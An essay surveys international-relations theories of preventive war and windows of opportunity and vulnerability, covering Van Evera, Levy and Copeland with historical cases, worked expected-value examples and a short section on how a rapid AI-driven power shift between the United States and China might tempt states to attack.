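# Windows of opportunity and vulnerability during rapid power shifts

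## What a window is, and how preventive war differs from other wars

In the study of war, a window is a period in which a changing balance of strength gives a state reason to act before it is too late. When one of two rival states is gaining on the other in soldiers, industry or technology, the leader of the state that is falling behind has to decide whether to act now, while the odds are still good, or wait and perhaps face a stronger opponent later. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta, and political scientists have since built several theories of major war on the same fear. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up those theories because they think AI could change the relative strength of the United States and China very quickly.

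A power shift is a change in the relative strength of two or more states. A state whose economy and army grow every year is still a declining state if its rival's grow faster, and the rival is then the rising state. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can gain by force something it will not be able to gain later. A window of vulnerability is a current or approaching period in which a state is open to attack or coercion by a stronger rival.

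The same power shift can look like a window of opportunity or a window of vulnerability. When Japan attacked Russia in February 1904, Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying its naval base at Port Arthur in Manchuria. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, names all three as sources of Japanese fear. The railway would carry troops across Siberia, letting Russia use far more of its strength in East Asia. Planners in Japan focused on possible gains, such as a free hand in Korea, would have seen a window of opportunity that the railway was about to close, while those focused on what Russia could do to Japan afterwards would have seen a window of vulnerability about to open.

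Leaders act on the windows they believe in, and they are often mistaken. In *Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera lists fluctuating power among five conditions that make war more likely. He argues that four of the five, including fluctuating power, are rare today, although policymakers often think they see them. His 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, describe windows as common in perception and rare in reality. Even a real shift in power is not enough to create a window. The railway was real, but Japan had a real window only if force was likely to succeed in 1904 and Russia would be a danger later.

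### Preventive and preemptive war

Levy defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to head off an adverse shift in power. The declining state reasons that fighting now is better than fighting later, because it fears that it will lose bargaining leverage, that its rival's demands will grow, and that war may come anyway under worse conditions. These fears matter more in its decision than the particular quarrel between the two states.

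Suppose a leader puts the chance of winning a war at 70 per cent today and 40 per cent in ten years, and cares only about keeping what the country has, which it would lose in a defeat. Fighting now keeps it with probability 0.7. If *q* is the chance of a later war, waiting keeps it with probability (1 − *q*) + 0.4*q*, or 1 − 0.6*q*. That drops below 0.7 only when *q* is above one half, and the damage from fighting raises the threshold further. Even with this steep a fall in the odds, fighting now makes sense only if the leader also expects a later war, or later demands that would take as much as a defeat would. Levy accordingly expects preventive action to be more likely where the declining state thinks its rival will exploit its new strength, for example because of an old rivalry or an unsettled border.

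Unlike a preventive war, a preemptive war begins because a state thinks an enemy attack is imminent and that striking first brings an advantage. Van Evera's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Levy separates the two by what the attacker wants. A preemptor would rather have no war but sees no choice, while a state acting preventively wants war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Van Evera (1984) explains in *The Cult of the Offensive* that an advantage in moving first tempts both sides, whereas a power shift gives only the declining side a reason to hurry, since the rising state does better by waiting.

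The remedies differ too. For first-move advantages, Van Evera recommends openness that makes surprise attacks difficult, limits on fast-arriving weapons, and strong protection for the forces a first strike would target. These measures can reassure a government that fears an attack next week, but they do much less for one that fears what its rival will be able to do in ten years.

Both motives can appear in a single crisis. Levy, drawing on the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame. Van Evera classes the Russian mobilisations of that July as preemptive, because Russia was trying to mobilise before the other side did. Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy rather than a type of war, partly because most wars have several causes. He can think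 of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause.

Some scholars define preventive war more broadly. Jonathan Renshon includes wars to forestall a loss of status or prestige, and Paul Schroeder includes wars to rescue a collapsing international order. Levy objects that these definitions put too many different causes under one name. The narrow definition leaves out some wars whose leaders did reason that now was better than later, but it separates the effects of power shifts from other things that make leaders impatient.

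### Limited attacks and peaceful answers

A preventive attack is any use of force or sabotage meant to stop a rival's rise, from a cyberattack to full war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and neither strike started a war. Levy thinks such strikes are most likely when a modest power shift would carry the rival across an important military threshold, the clearest example being acquiring nuclear weapons. A limited strike can still grow into a war if the target fights back.

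A declining state can also respond without attacking, by building up its arms, finding allies, repairing its economy or making concessions. Levy observes that Britain did not fight a preventive war when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting nuclear weapons. British leaders chose to appease Germany in the mid-1930s, and in Levy's view the critical reason was that they expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Concessions make more sense when a state expects this. A state that expects its rival to keep growing stronger has to worry that each concession will bring a larger demand, because the rival cannot credibly promise now how it will use its strength later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

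### Why a state that wants only safety may attack

This reasoning can lead even a security-seeking state to start a war. Such a state wants to survive and keep what it has, and unlike a greedy state, it does not want to expand for its own sake.

Part of the explanation is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping and saw the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right about the fleet. But they overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

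Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show how fear alone can defeat cooperation. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a smaller meal and the others get almost nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who will starve without food that day may take the rabbit at the first doubt about the others. Similarly, a state that a surprise attack could destroy has reason to strike at a slight provocation, while a state that can absorb a blow can wait and see. People can disagree about which kind of state they live in, as American officials did when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

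The danger also depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. When attackers have the advantage, Van Evera argues, a small change in the ratio of forces produces a large change in what each side can conquer, so a small power shift opens a wide window. A mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can have the same effect. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders before 1914, yet European generals still believed in attack. The French commander Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that faster-firing guns favored the attacker. If 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders each fire once a minute, the attackers have a surplus of 1,000 bullets a minute, and with guns that fire ten times as fast the surplus becomes 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out that the defenders are in trenches and the attackers are crossing open ground.

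Nuclear weapons can give even a much weaker state strong protection if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, so an attacker has to expect terrible damage even if it is ahead in everything else. In Jervis's view, mutual deterrence of this kind works much like strong defences, because it makes states hard to exploit and makes a breakdown of cooperation harmful to everyone. A declining state with secure retaliatory forces should therefore have less to fear from its decline, unless its leaders come to doubt that those forces will survive.

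Leaders may attack to make their state safer if they conclude that waiting would leave it defenceless against a rival. Van Evera calls this "defensive aggression" and expects more of it where conquest looks easy, as states try to gain better borders, weaken dangerous neighbours or remove hostile governments. On Van Evera's account, China fought the United States in Korea in 1950 to prevent an American invasion of Manchuria that it feared was coming. Germany's motives before 1914 are less clear. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to bother planting trees on the family estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. But another senior official, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, admitted in 1910 that if Germany did not bring about a war, nobody else would. Van Evera grants that German elites sometimes used security as a pretext, but argues that the security argument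 still mattered because the public believed it.

Taliaferro, in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, describes the defensive realist view that states often expand because their leaders wrongly believe aggression is the only way to be secure. Whether a state is driven by greed or fear affects how a rival should respond. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard answer to a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and clear resolve, but that an insecure state poses a harder problem. The same weapons and warnings may persuade its leaders that they were right to be afraid.

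### Artificial intelligence and the older theory

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the threshold at greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every economically relevant domain. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs when AI systems help build better systems, which are then more useful in building the next ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages may already be visible in coding agents' work for AI developers. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state get its way against all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI could provide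 one, because the leading state would first have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level, which would take several demanding technical achievements at once.

People who expect these developments have turned to the theory of preventive war because the power shift they foresee would be large, fast and possibly permanent. Levy expects the incentive to fight early to grow with the size of the coming shift and with the belief that it will last. Speed may add to the incentive, since a fast shift leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion, and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets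 out both arguments. Patell and Guest argue that foreign governments might risk nuclear war if they merely believed that American AI threatened their survival. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack, including that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which James Fearon expects to go on deterring attack. They still think a state might take the risk, especially if it could see that a rival's intelligence explosion had begun.

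## Van Evera's account of how windows lead to war

Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. Historians had long described particular wars as preventive, but until the 1980s few scholars asked whether or how power shifts cause wars. Van Evera's answer has seven parts. The best known is that a declining state may attack before it weakens. Most of the others concern diplomacy. A power shift makes it harder for two states to settle quarrels they could otherwise have settled. Van Evera estimates that nine major wars since 1756 arguably grew out of windows or mistaken beliefs in them.

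Windows differ in their causes and in how long they stay open. Some arise inside states, when one side's economy or army grows faster than the other's. The Confederate states seceded in 1861 partly because they feared that the North would outgrow them. Other windows come from changes in alliances. Turkey attacked Russia in 1853 partly to make use of British and French backing that might not last.

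Economic growth and arms programmes usually open long windows, sometimes called strategic. Short, tactical windows come from quick moves such as mobilising an army or shipping troops. In 1755, while Britain and France were negotiating over the Ohio Valley, France hurried soldiers to North America on warships stripped of their guns. Britain seized the chance to attack the fleet, and the talks stopped. The talks had been close to success, since French leaders were just discovering that false intelligence had caused much of the dispute. A state can also face a long and a short window at the same time, as Germany believed it did in 1914.

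### From a power shift to a war

Windows lead to war most directly when leaders decide that war now is better than war later. Egypt agreed to buy many Czech weapons in 1955. Israel attacked the next year, partly because those weapons would make Egypt much stronger and partly because Britain and France were, for once, willing to fight on its side. Levy adds that Israeli leaders already thought a "second round" of war was inevitable, which gave them less reason to wait.

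A declining state may also take more risks in diplomacy without deciding on war. Leaders who think a war now would be less bad than one later worry less about stumbling into war. In 1953 one of President Eisenhower's study groups warned that time was working against the United States. It recommended an aggressive political strategy and admitted that this carried a substantial risk of general war. Van Evera describes a related argument for using a crisis to test a rival's intentions. On this view, a rival that fights would have fought later anyway, so nothing is lost. The reasoning is poor, because a threatened state may fight back even if it had no plan to attack.

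In both of these paths, the rising state has as much reason to avoid a war for now as the declining state has to start one, so it ought to be willing to make concessions to keep the peace. Van Evera's other paths help explain why the two sides often fail to reach such a deal.

One obstacle is the commitment problem. The declining state will later be too weak to enforce promises that its rival makes now. Van Evera's example is Palestine in the 1930s, where Arab leaders feared that the Zionists would break any agreement once the Jewish population had grown. David Ben-Gurion, who negotiated with them, later agreed that they had a point.

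Haste is another obstacle, because it can end talks before they succeed or leave a state no time to warn its opponent. In 1939 Stalin wanted bases in Finland before Germany turned east, so the Soviet Union broke off negotiations and attacked before the Finns realised that refusing meant war. Van Evera thinks that with more time Finland would probably have conceded enough to keep the peace. In Korea, American forces landed at Inchon on 15 September 1950 and routed the North Korean army. They could destroy it only by pursuing it before it regrouped, so President Truman decided within twelve days to send them into North Korea, before China had delivered a clear warning.

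The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how extra time can help policymakers find alternatives to force. For the first three days, most American policymakers found the case for an air strike on the Soviet missiles compelling. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine only on the fourth day, and didn't see until the twelfth that a promise not to invade Cuba might end the crisis.

Rising states also have reason to hide their grievances and ambitions until they are strong. Hitler spent the early years of German rearmament professing peace, and his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later boasted that this had got Germany through the "danger zone". Concealment helped Germany avoid an early attack, but Van Evera argues that it made the later war harder to prevent. Britain and France rearmed late, and Hitler underestimated the coalition that eventually formed against Germany.

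Windows also lead both sides to expect war, which makes other dangers worse. A rising state that fears a preventive attack may strike first. If the balance seems likely to swing back and forth, each side may worry about the other's next opportunity. In November 1939 Hitler argued that Germany should attack France because it could turn against the Soviet Union only when it was free in the west.

Finally, a power shift that passes peacefully can still cause a war later. The state that has risen wants privileges to match its new strength, as Germany did when it demanded a larger empire before 1914. The state that has declined may refuse because it fears that one concession will bring more demands. Van Evera draws on the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who holds that no risen state has ever accepted the old arrangement.

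### Easy conquest, arms races and secrecy

How much a power shift matters depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs to conquer a defender. Suppose that a declining state has twice its rival's forces today and will have half its rival's forces later. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither state can conquer the other before or after the shift. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, the declining state can conquer its rival today, and its rival can conquer it later.

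Let *x* be the ratio of the declining state's forces to its rival's, and let *k* be the force ratio an attacker needs to conquer. The declining state can conquer its rival when *x* is at least *k*, and the rival can conquer it when *x* is 1/*k* or less. Between those values neither can conquer the other, so power can shift a long way without opening a window for conquest. This range runs from one third to three when *k* is 3, but only from two thirds to one and a half when *k* is 1.5.

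The calculation also separates opportunity from vulnerability. If *k* is 3 and *x* falls from 4 to 2, the declining state loses its chance to conquer but is in no danger of being conquered. Real wars depend on more than a single ratio, and Levy notes that even a limited shift can reduce a state's bargaining leverage.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) gives a second reason why easy conquest makes windows more dangerous: a declining state has a better chance of stopping its rival's rise by force. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that easy conquest should instead make leaders more careful, because losing a war could mean losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who ever made this argument. His reply is weaker than it looks, because the survey behind *Causes of War* centred on thirty wars, and leaders who kept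 the peace for fear of total defeat would seldom appear in it.

Arms races open windows because the two sides rarely build at the same pace. In 1933 Britain and France together spent about twice as much on defence as Germany. In 1937 and 1938 Germany spent about twice as much as they did, although their greater combined industry would let them overtake it again once they mobilised fully. Secrecy makes these swings larger because a government responds slowly to a build-up it does not know about. British intelligence underestimated the German build-up as it grew. Van Evera expects more arms racing and more secrecy where conquest is easy, because insecure states want larger forces and have more to lose if an enemy learns their plans.

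### Real and imagined windows

Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, and Van Evera quotes the remark with approval. Yet by Van Evera's own account, Bismarck went to war with Austria in 1866 partly because Austria had not finished its military reforms and no other power was likely to intervene.

Van Evera concludes that many preventive wars, and perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them, because their windows did not exist or were too small to use. His examples include France in 1792 and 1870, the United States in 1812, the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914, 1939, 1940 and 1941, Japan in 1941, and Israel in 1956. He thinks preventive war benefited Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967, and the United States against Iraq in 1991.

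A war's outcome is an imperfect guide to whether a window was real. A state can lose a war it had good odds of winning, or win one it did not need to fight. Israel's quick victory in 1967 does not show what would have happened if Israel had waited. Leaders also have to judge before they know the outcome, but they can check the beliefs behind the claim that a window exists: that the rival is gaining, that its gains will change what it can do, that force would work now, and that the rival would use its advantage later.

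The American debate about Soviet missiles in the late 1970s shows why these checks matter. Many Americans believed that new Soviet long-range missiles had opened a window of vulnerability. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by Pavel Podvig, describes how this idea became prominent even though some experts argued at the time that any nuclear attack would be too uncertain for the Soviet Union to exploit its supposed advantage. Podvig concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the missiles and that the window never existed. He holds the mistaken sense of vulnerability largely responsible for the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and for the accompanying rise in Cold War tension.

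A state can also misjudge how a rival will use its growing strength, even if it is right that the rival is growing stronger. Van Evera suggests that Southern leaders might have put off secession in 1861 if they had felt less rushed. With more time, they might have realised that the North would fight to stop them but did not intend to destroy the South's social order.

Van Evera asks why leaders so often imagine windows but does not settle the question. He suggests that armed forces protect their budgets and independence by encouraging civilians to believe in windows, and that flattering national histories make a neighbour's hostility look unprovoked. He adds that governments tend to punish people who challenge official ideas, and may keep their strategy vague so that outsiders cannot evaluate it. He left these explanations for another book, and *Causes of War* does not test them. They are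 still a reason to ask who produced an alarming estimate and whether anyone without a stake in it had a chance to check it.

### Lebow's question

Van Evera counts the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's article *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984) among the sceptical works on the subject. If states often see a window but do not act on it, windows alone explain little about why wars start. In *The Past and Future of War*, a later work, Lebow finds that the most aggressive states have been rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony. He also argues that states rarely choose the largest wars, which come from miscalculations about other states' strength or resolve.

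Van Evera's cases include windows that states did not use. Britain and France did not attack Germany between 1933 and 1935, while it was still rearming. The United States raised its defence spending from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954 and gained a large but temporary lead over the Soviet Union. In September 1953 Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment. He did not start one, and Van Evera accepts that this is a failed prediction.

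Van Evera replies that windows can change what a state does even when it does not attack. Drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, he shows that American policy was cautious in 1950 and 1951, when officials thought the country was weak, and became much tougher from 1952. Early plans for Berlin called for a mild response even if the Soviet Union attacked the city, while later plans called for general war. Soviet policy grew more careful over the same period. Van Evera also cites Lebow's earlier book, *Between Peace and War*, in which Lebow found that fear of decline was a major motive for the states that provoked several dangerous crises.

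He can also reply that a window leads to war only under certain conditions, and that these were missing. American leaders expected their superiority to fade into equality, not weakness. They thought a war would be very costly and that their allies would disapprove, and Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death. Britain and France greatly underestimated how aggressive Germany was, so they did not expect to have to fight it later.

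These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. Levy instead argues that Britain held back mainly because its leaders thought Germany's advantage would not last. Scott Silverstone, whose research Levy discusses, emphasises a British fear that even a successful preventive war would leave an unstable and illegitimate postwar order. With this many conditions to choose from, a scholar can explain almost any peaceful outcome after the fact.

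Van Evera's method also leaves much of Lebow's question open. He studied Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954, and asked whether leaders who saw windows behaved as his theory predicts. He did not test whether wars are more common where windows are larger, because measuring windows throughout history would take an enormous effort. His case studies can show that windows influenced decisions, but not how often leaders see a window and do nothing.

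Hitler's ideology called for conquest in the east, yet Germany also attacked France, fought Britain and declared war on the United States. Van Evera argues that Hitler's beliefs about passing opportunities explain these western wars better than his ideology does. But Van Evera says that Hitler also used window arguments to win over doubtful generals in 1939, so some of what he told them may show what he thought would persuade them rather than why he wanted war.

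### When a declining state is likely to act

Levy's conditions help explain why some windows lead to war and others do not. He considers the size, permanence, and speed of the shift, and the hostility of the rival. He includes speed partly because leaders cannot know how far a rival will rise, so they may take a fast rise as a sign of a large one.

Levy thinks a power shift is more likely to lead to preventive war when only two great powers dominate. When there are several, a declining state has a better chance of finding allies against its rival instead of using force. It also has more to fear from a costly war, which could leave it exposed to a third power.

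A declining state also considers its chance of winning now and the cost of fighting. Both depend partly on what other states will do, since an attack on one rival may bring in its allies, and on how the declining state plans to fight. In *Power Shifts, Strategy and War*, Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers and concluded that the likelihood of war depended mainly on whether the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy or an attrition strategy. A manoeuvre strategy aims for a quick victory by outflanking and disrupting the enemy, while an attrition strategy aims to wear the enemy down in a long and expensive war. If Lee is right, two states facing the same decline could make opposite choices because their armies had prepared for different kinds of war.

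Levy adds that the value of a limited strike also depends on how soon the rival could rebuild. A strike that delays a weapons programme by only a few years may not be worth the risk of retaliation, because the attacker will soon face the same decision again.

Domestic politics and psychology can make leaders more or less willing to fight a preventive war. An elected leader suffers politically for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. Levy thinks this may restrain democracies, though he rejects the stronger claim that they never fight preventive wars. Psychologists have found that people tend to take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so a leader who sees decline as a loss may accept a gamble that would otherwise look reckless.

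Levy does not say how much weight each condition should carry, and he does not think scholars know which kinds of power shift frighten leaders most. Statistical studies usually measure armies, economies and populations, which change gradually, so they can miss a sudden jump in power from an arms purchase or a technological breakthrough. He describes most work on preventive war as a set of separate hypotheses and credits Dale Copeland with a more integrated theory.

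## Copeland's theory of major war and declining powers

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, developed dynamic differentials theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) as a single explanation of which state starts a major war, when it acts and what it tries first. He argues that the state most likely to start one is militarily dominant but expects to decline. The danger is greatest when the decline looks deep and nothing short of war seems likely to stop it. Such a state is strong enough to attack and, unlike a rising state, has a reason not to wait.

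Copeland uses "major war" narrowly. According to *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another realist reading of the origins of major war"), Wei Zongyou's (2002) detailed Chinese review of Copeland's book, the term means a war of the highest intensity that draws in all the great powers and could well destroy one or more of them. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 does not qualify, because it led only to a war between two states. A limited strike on a nuclear reactor also falls outside the theory.

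### What Copeland found missing in older theories

Realists explain international politics mainly by the relative power of states. Copeland built his theory from three older realist theories, each of which he thought was partly right.

Copeland shares the classical realists' interest in how unequal states are, but he argues that they focused on who was stronger at a given moment and paid too little attention to which way the balance was moving. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau held that war is likely when one state is much stronger than the others and unlikely when the great powers are evenly matched. Yet the two alliances that fought in 1914 were about equal. Evenly matched rivals also fought in earlier periods when there were only two great powers: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs.

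Neorealists, led by Kenneth Waltz, start from anarchy, the absence of any authority that could protect states from one another. Copeland agrees with them that states seeking only security can still end up in devastating wars. But he objects that anarchy is constant and the number of great powers seldom changes, so neither can explain why a peaceful decade gives way to a violent one. Waltz accepted this limit and looked for the causes of such changes inside states. Copeland thinks Waltz gave up too soon, because relative power can change greatly while the number of great powers stays the same.

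Hegemonic stability theorists, chiefly A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin, study changing power, but they expect the rising challenger to start the war. Copeland sees no reason for a state to attack while it is still rising, because it could win more easily by waiting.

### Military, economic and potential power

Copeland distinguishes three kinds of power. Military power is the strength of a state's forces. Economic power is the total activity of its economy, which gross national product roughly measures. Potential power is everything a state could eventually turn into economic output, including its population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

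A state can lead in military power but trail in economic and potential power. Suppose it has the best army in the region but a smaller economy and population than its neighbour. It may be ahead because it industrialised earlier or because it spends a larger share of its income on soldiers, and the neighbour can eventually do both. As the neighbour builds factories and schools, it can afford more weapons every year, while the leading state has little room to increase its spending. An arms race would only use up the leader's smaller resources faster. In Copeland's account, German leaders before 1914 were in this position. They were confident in their army but worried by Russia's rapid industrialisation and far greater potential.

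According to Wei, Copeland distinguishes this kind of decline from two others. In one, a state's economic, technological and social foundations stagnate while its rivals' improve. In the other, which Copeland calls a power oscillation, a rival gains a temporary advantage by doing well in an arms race or finding new allies. Copeland expects stagnation and inferior potential to cause deep decline that leaders see as irreversible, and therefore to lead to preventive war. An oscillation usually leads only to tougher policies or a crisis, because the state can hope to shift the balance back. Van Evera, by contrast, counts arms races among the main sources of dangerous windows.

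### Why the number of great powers matters

In a multipolar system, one with three or more great powers, a state that tries to dominate can expect several of the others to resist it, separately or together. Copeland therefore expects a declining state to start a major war only if it has a marked military lead over each of its rivals. He thinks Germany had such a lead in both world wars. He cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that put Germany's mobilised military power almost level with that of Britain, France and Russia combined in 1914, and at almost twice that of Britain and France together in 1939–40.

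In a bipolar system, the declining state has only one serious opponent to beat, and no third state is strong enough to decide the outcome. It may therefore attack when the two great powers are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. Copeland uses this argument to account for the three evenly matched pairs that classical realists struggled to explain.

Copeland disagrees with the neorealists, who consider bipolar systems safer than multipolar ones. They argue that two great powers are less likely to be dragged into war by small allies, stand firmer in distant disputes, and are less likely to neglect their own defences. Copeland answers that states in a multipolar system can form alliances to restrain a stronger power when their own arms are not enough. When some neorealists worried that the end of the Cold War would bring back a dangerous multipolar world, he replied that large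 changes in the balance of power mattered more than the number of powers.

The Cold War is a difficult case for this view because two great powers faced each other for more than forty years without a major war. Copeland's explanation depends on what a declining state can do other than start a major war.

### The declining leader's choice

A leader who foresees decline can accommodate the rival, build up arms, take a hard line, start a crisis or go to war. Accommodation carries the least immediate danger but usually lets the decline continue. Arming and hard-line policies such as containment may slow it, but they also increase hostility. A crisis may force the rival to give up whatever is shifting the balance, but it can also escalate into a war that neither government intended.

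Copeland assumes that a rational leader compares the danger of decline with the danger of such an accidental war. If a mild policy can halt the decline, the leader should choose it. Hard-line policies and crises make sense when mild policies fail, and war makes sense only when everything else looks likely to fail.

An invented example shows how the choice can change. Suppose a leader values staying safe without a major war at 100, winning a major war at 70 because of the destruction, and losing one at 0. The country has a 60 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 20 per cent chance after it declines. War is therefore worth 42 today (0.6 × 70) and 14 after the decline (0.2 × 70).

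Let *d* be the chance that continued decline ends in a major war. A deeper decline raises *d*, since a weaker state is easier to attack. If accommodation carries no immediate risk but does not slow the decline, its expected value is 100(1 − *d*) + 14*d*, or 100 − 86*d*.

A crisis has a 30 per cent chance of escalating into a war fought at today's odds. If it does not escalate, it has a chance *h* of ending the decline. Its expected value is 0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × [100 − 86*d*(1 − *h*)].

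| Situation | Accommodation | Crisis | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild decline that a crisis could stop (*d* = 0.1, *h* = 0.8) | 91 | 81 | 42 |
| Serious decline that a crisis could stop (*d* = 0.5, *h* = 0.8) | 57 | 77 | 42 |
| Deep decline that a crisis could stop (*d* = 0.9, *h* = 0.8) | 23 | 72 | 42 |
| Deep decline that nothing short of war can stop (*d* = 0.9, *h* = 0) | 23 | 28 | 42 |

As the decline deepens, the leader moves from accommodation to a crisis. War becomes the best choice only when a crisis would no longer work. With *d* at 0.9, this happens when *h* falls below about one quarter. The 30 per cent risk of escalation doesn't affect the choice between a crisis and war, because a crisis that escalates leads to the same war that the leader would otherwise start deliberately. Arming and hard-line policies would fit between accommodation and a crisis, with smaller risks and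 usually smaller chances of success.

This reasoning lets Copeland apply one theory to wars and to dangerous crises that ended peacefully. He also uses it to explain the Cold War, arguing that even a serious decline need not lead a state to attack as long as it can protect its position by containment or a crisis.

### The wars and crises Copeland studied

The book covers thirteen cases. Seven are wars before 1900: the three bipolar ones already mentioned, the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars. The others are the two world wars, the origins of the Cold War, the two Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis. Copeland concludes that a declining great power brought on all nine wars, and that the state that foresaw its decline began the dangerous phase of each Cold War crisis.

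Copeland's evidence is much more extensive for the twentieth century than for the seven earlier wars. He gives the twentieth century five chapters and uses government documents from several countries, but covers all the earlier wars in one chapter. His theory fits all nine wars, which is striking, but that result depends on how he decides that a state was declining.

### Feared decline and real decline

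A state can rise relative to one rival while declining relative to another. Germany had overtaken Britain by 1913, according to figures from Organski and Kugler that Copeland quotes, yet he classes Germany as declining because of Russia. His three kinds of power make such judgements more precise, but they also make decline easier to find, because most great powers will be losing ground to some rival in at least one of them.

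In Copeland's theory, a state's behavior depends on how its leaders expect its power to change. He assumes that leaders are rational, so their expectations should follow the evidence, and a researcher can compare their fears with figures for output, population and planned armaments. Leaders' statements are weaker evidence because leaders may make them to win over doubters, as Hitler did in 1939.

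Historians disagree about whether German fears before the First World War pass this test. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, the historian Stephen Schuker shares much of Copeland's view of German responsibility. But he argues that German leaders had not analysed their position carefully and had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, thinks that German worries about a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable.

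Schuker and Jervis are partly addressing different questions. Whether Russia was growing stronger is separate from whether it would have used its strength against Germany. Copeland assumes that states are uncertain about each other's future intentions, and he treats this uncertainty as enough to make decline frightening. But how frightening it is depends on the probabilities. In the example above, if *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, accommodation becomes the best choice even when nothing can stop the decline, because it is then worth 48, compared with 42 for war.

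Later realists have studied how rising states use their strength. Joshua Shifrinson's book *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, the subject of Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, tries to explain why some rising states prey on declining ones and others do not. If a rising state's behavior can be predicted, a declining state can base its policy on that prediction rather than on its worst fears.

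### Ideology and domestic politics

Copeland holds the internal features of states constant to isolate the effects of power. He argues that Germany started the Second World War mainly because it feared Soviet growth, and he rejects explanations based on Hitler's lust for power or Nazi nationalism. Wei, who admires the book, expects some readers to resist its account of both world wars. Their resistance is reasonable in Hitler's case because he also had ideological reasons for wanting to conquer the Soviet Union. Documents that show fear of Soviet growth therefore do not establish that this fear was the decisive motive.

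Other early responses were favourable. Reed (2001), reviewing *The Origins of Major War*, judged Copeland's diagnosis and advice substantially correct, but said the book offered only "some evidence" for its explanation. Marc Trachtenberg, who later disagreed with Copeland about 1914, praised the book's use of historical sources in an endorsement for the publisher.

Benjamin Fordham criticizes Copeland more sharply in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' 2016 roundtable on Copeland's next book, *Economic Interdependence and War*. Copeland concluded in the book that domestic politics "hardly ever" matters in decisions about war and peace. Fordham thinks this conclusion rests on how seldom leaders mention domestic pressure in the documents. But such pressure can also determine who becomes a leader. In Japan before Pearl Harbor, assassinations helped produce a group of uncompromising decision-makers,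 who may have had no need to discuss domestic politics because they already agreed.

Fordham adds that leaders differ in how much they care about the future and how willing they are to take risks. These differences would also affect the earlier book's reasoning. In the invented example, war beats accommodation when *d* is above about 0.67. A leader who minded the destruction less, and valued victory at 95 instead of 70, would prefer war when *d* was above about 0.53. Two leaders who agreed about the balance of power could therefore make opposite choices.

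Fordham also objects that the later book examines only wars, crises and the periods leading up to them. It therefore leaves out relations that stayed peaceful, such as those between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. *The Origins of Major War* has the same weakness. All thirteen of its cases involved a war or a dangerous confrontation, so, like Van Evera's case studies, they leave out states that expected to decline but kept the peace.

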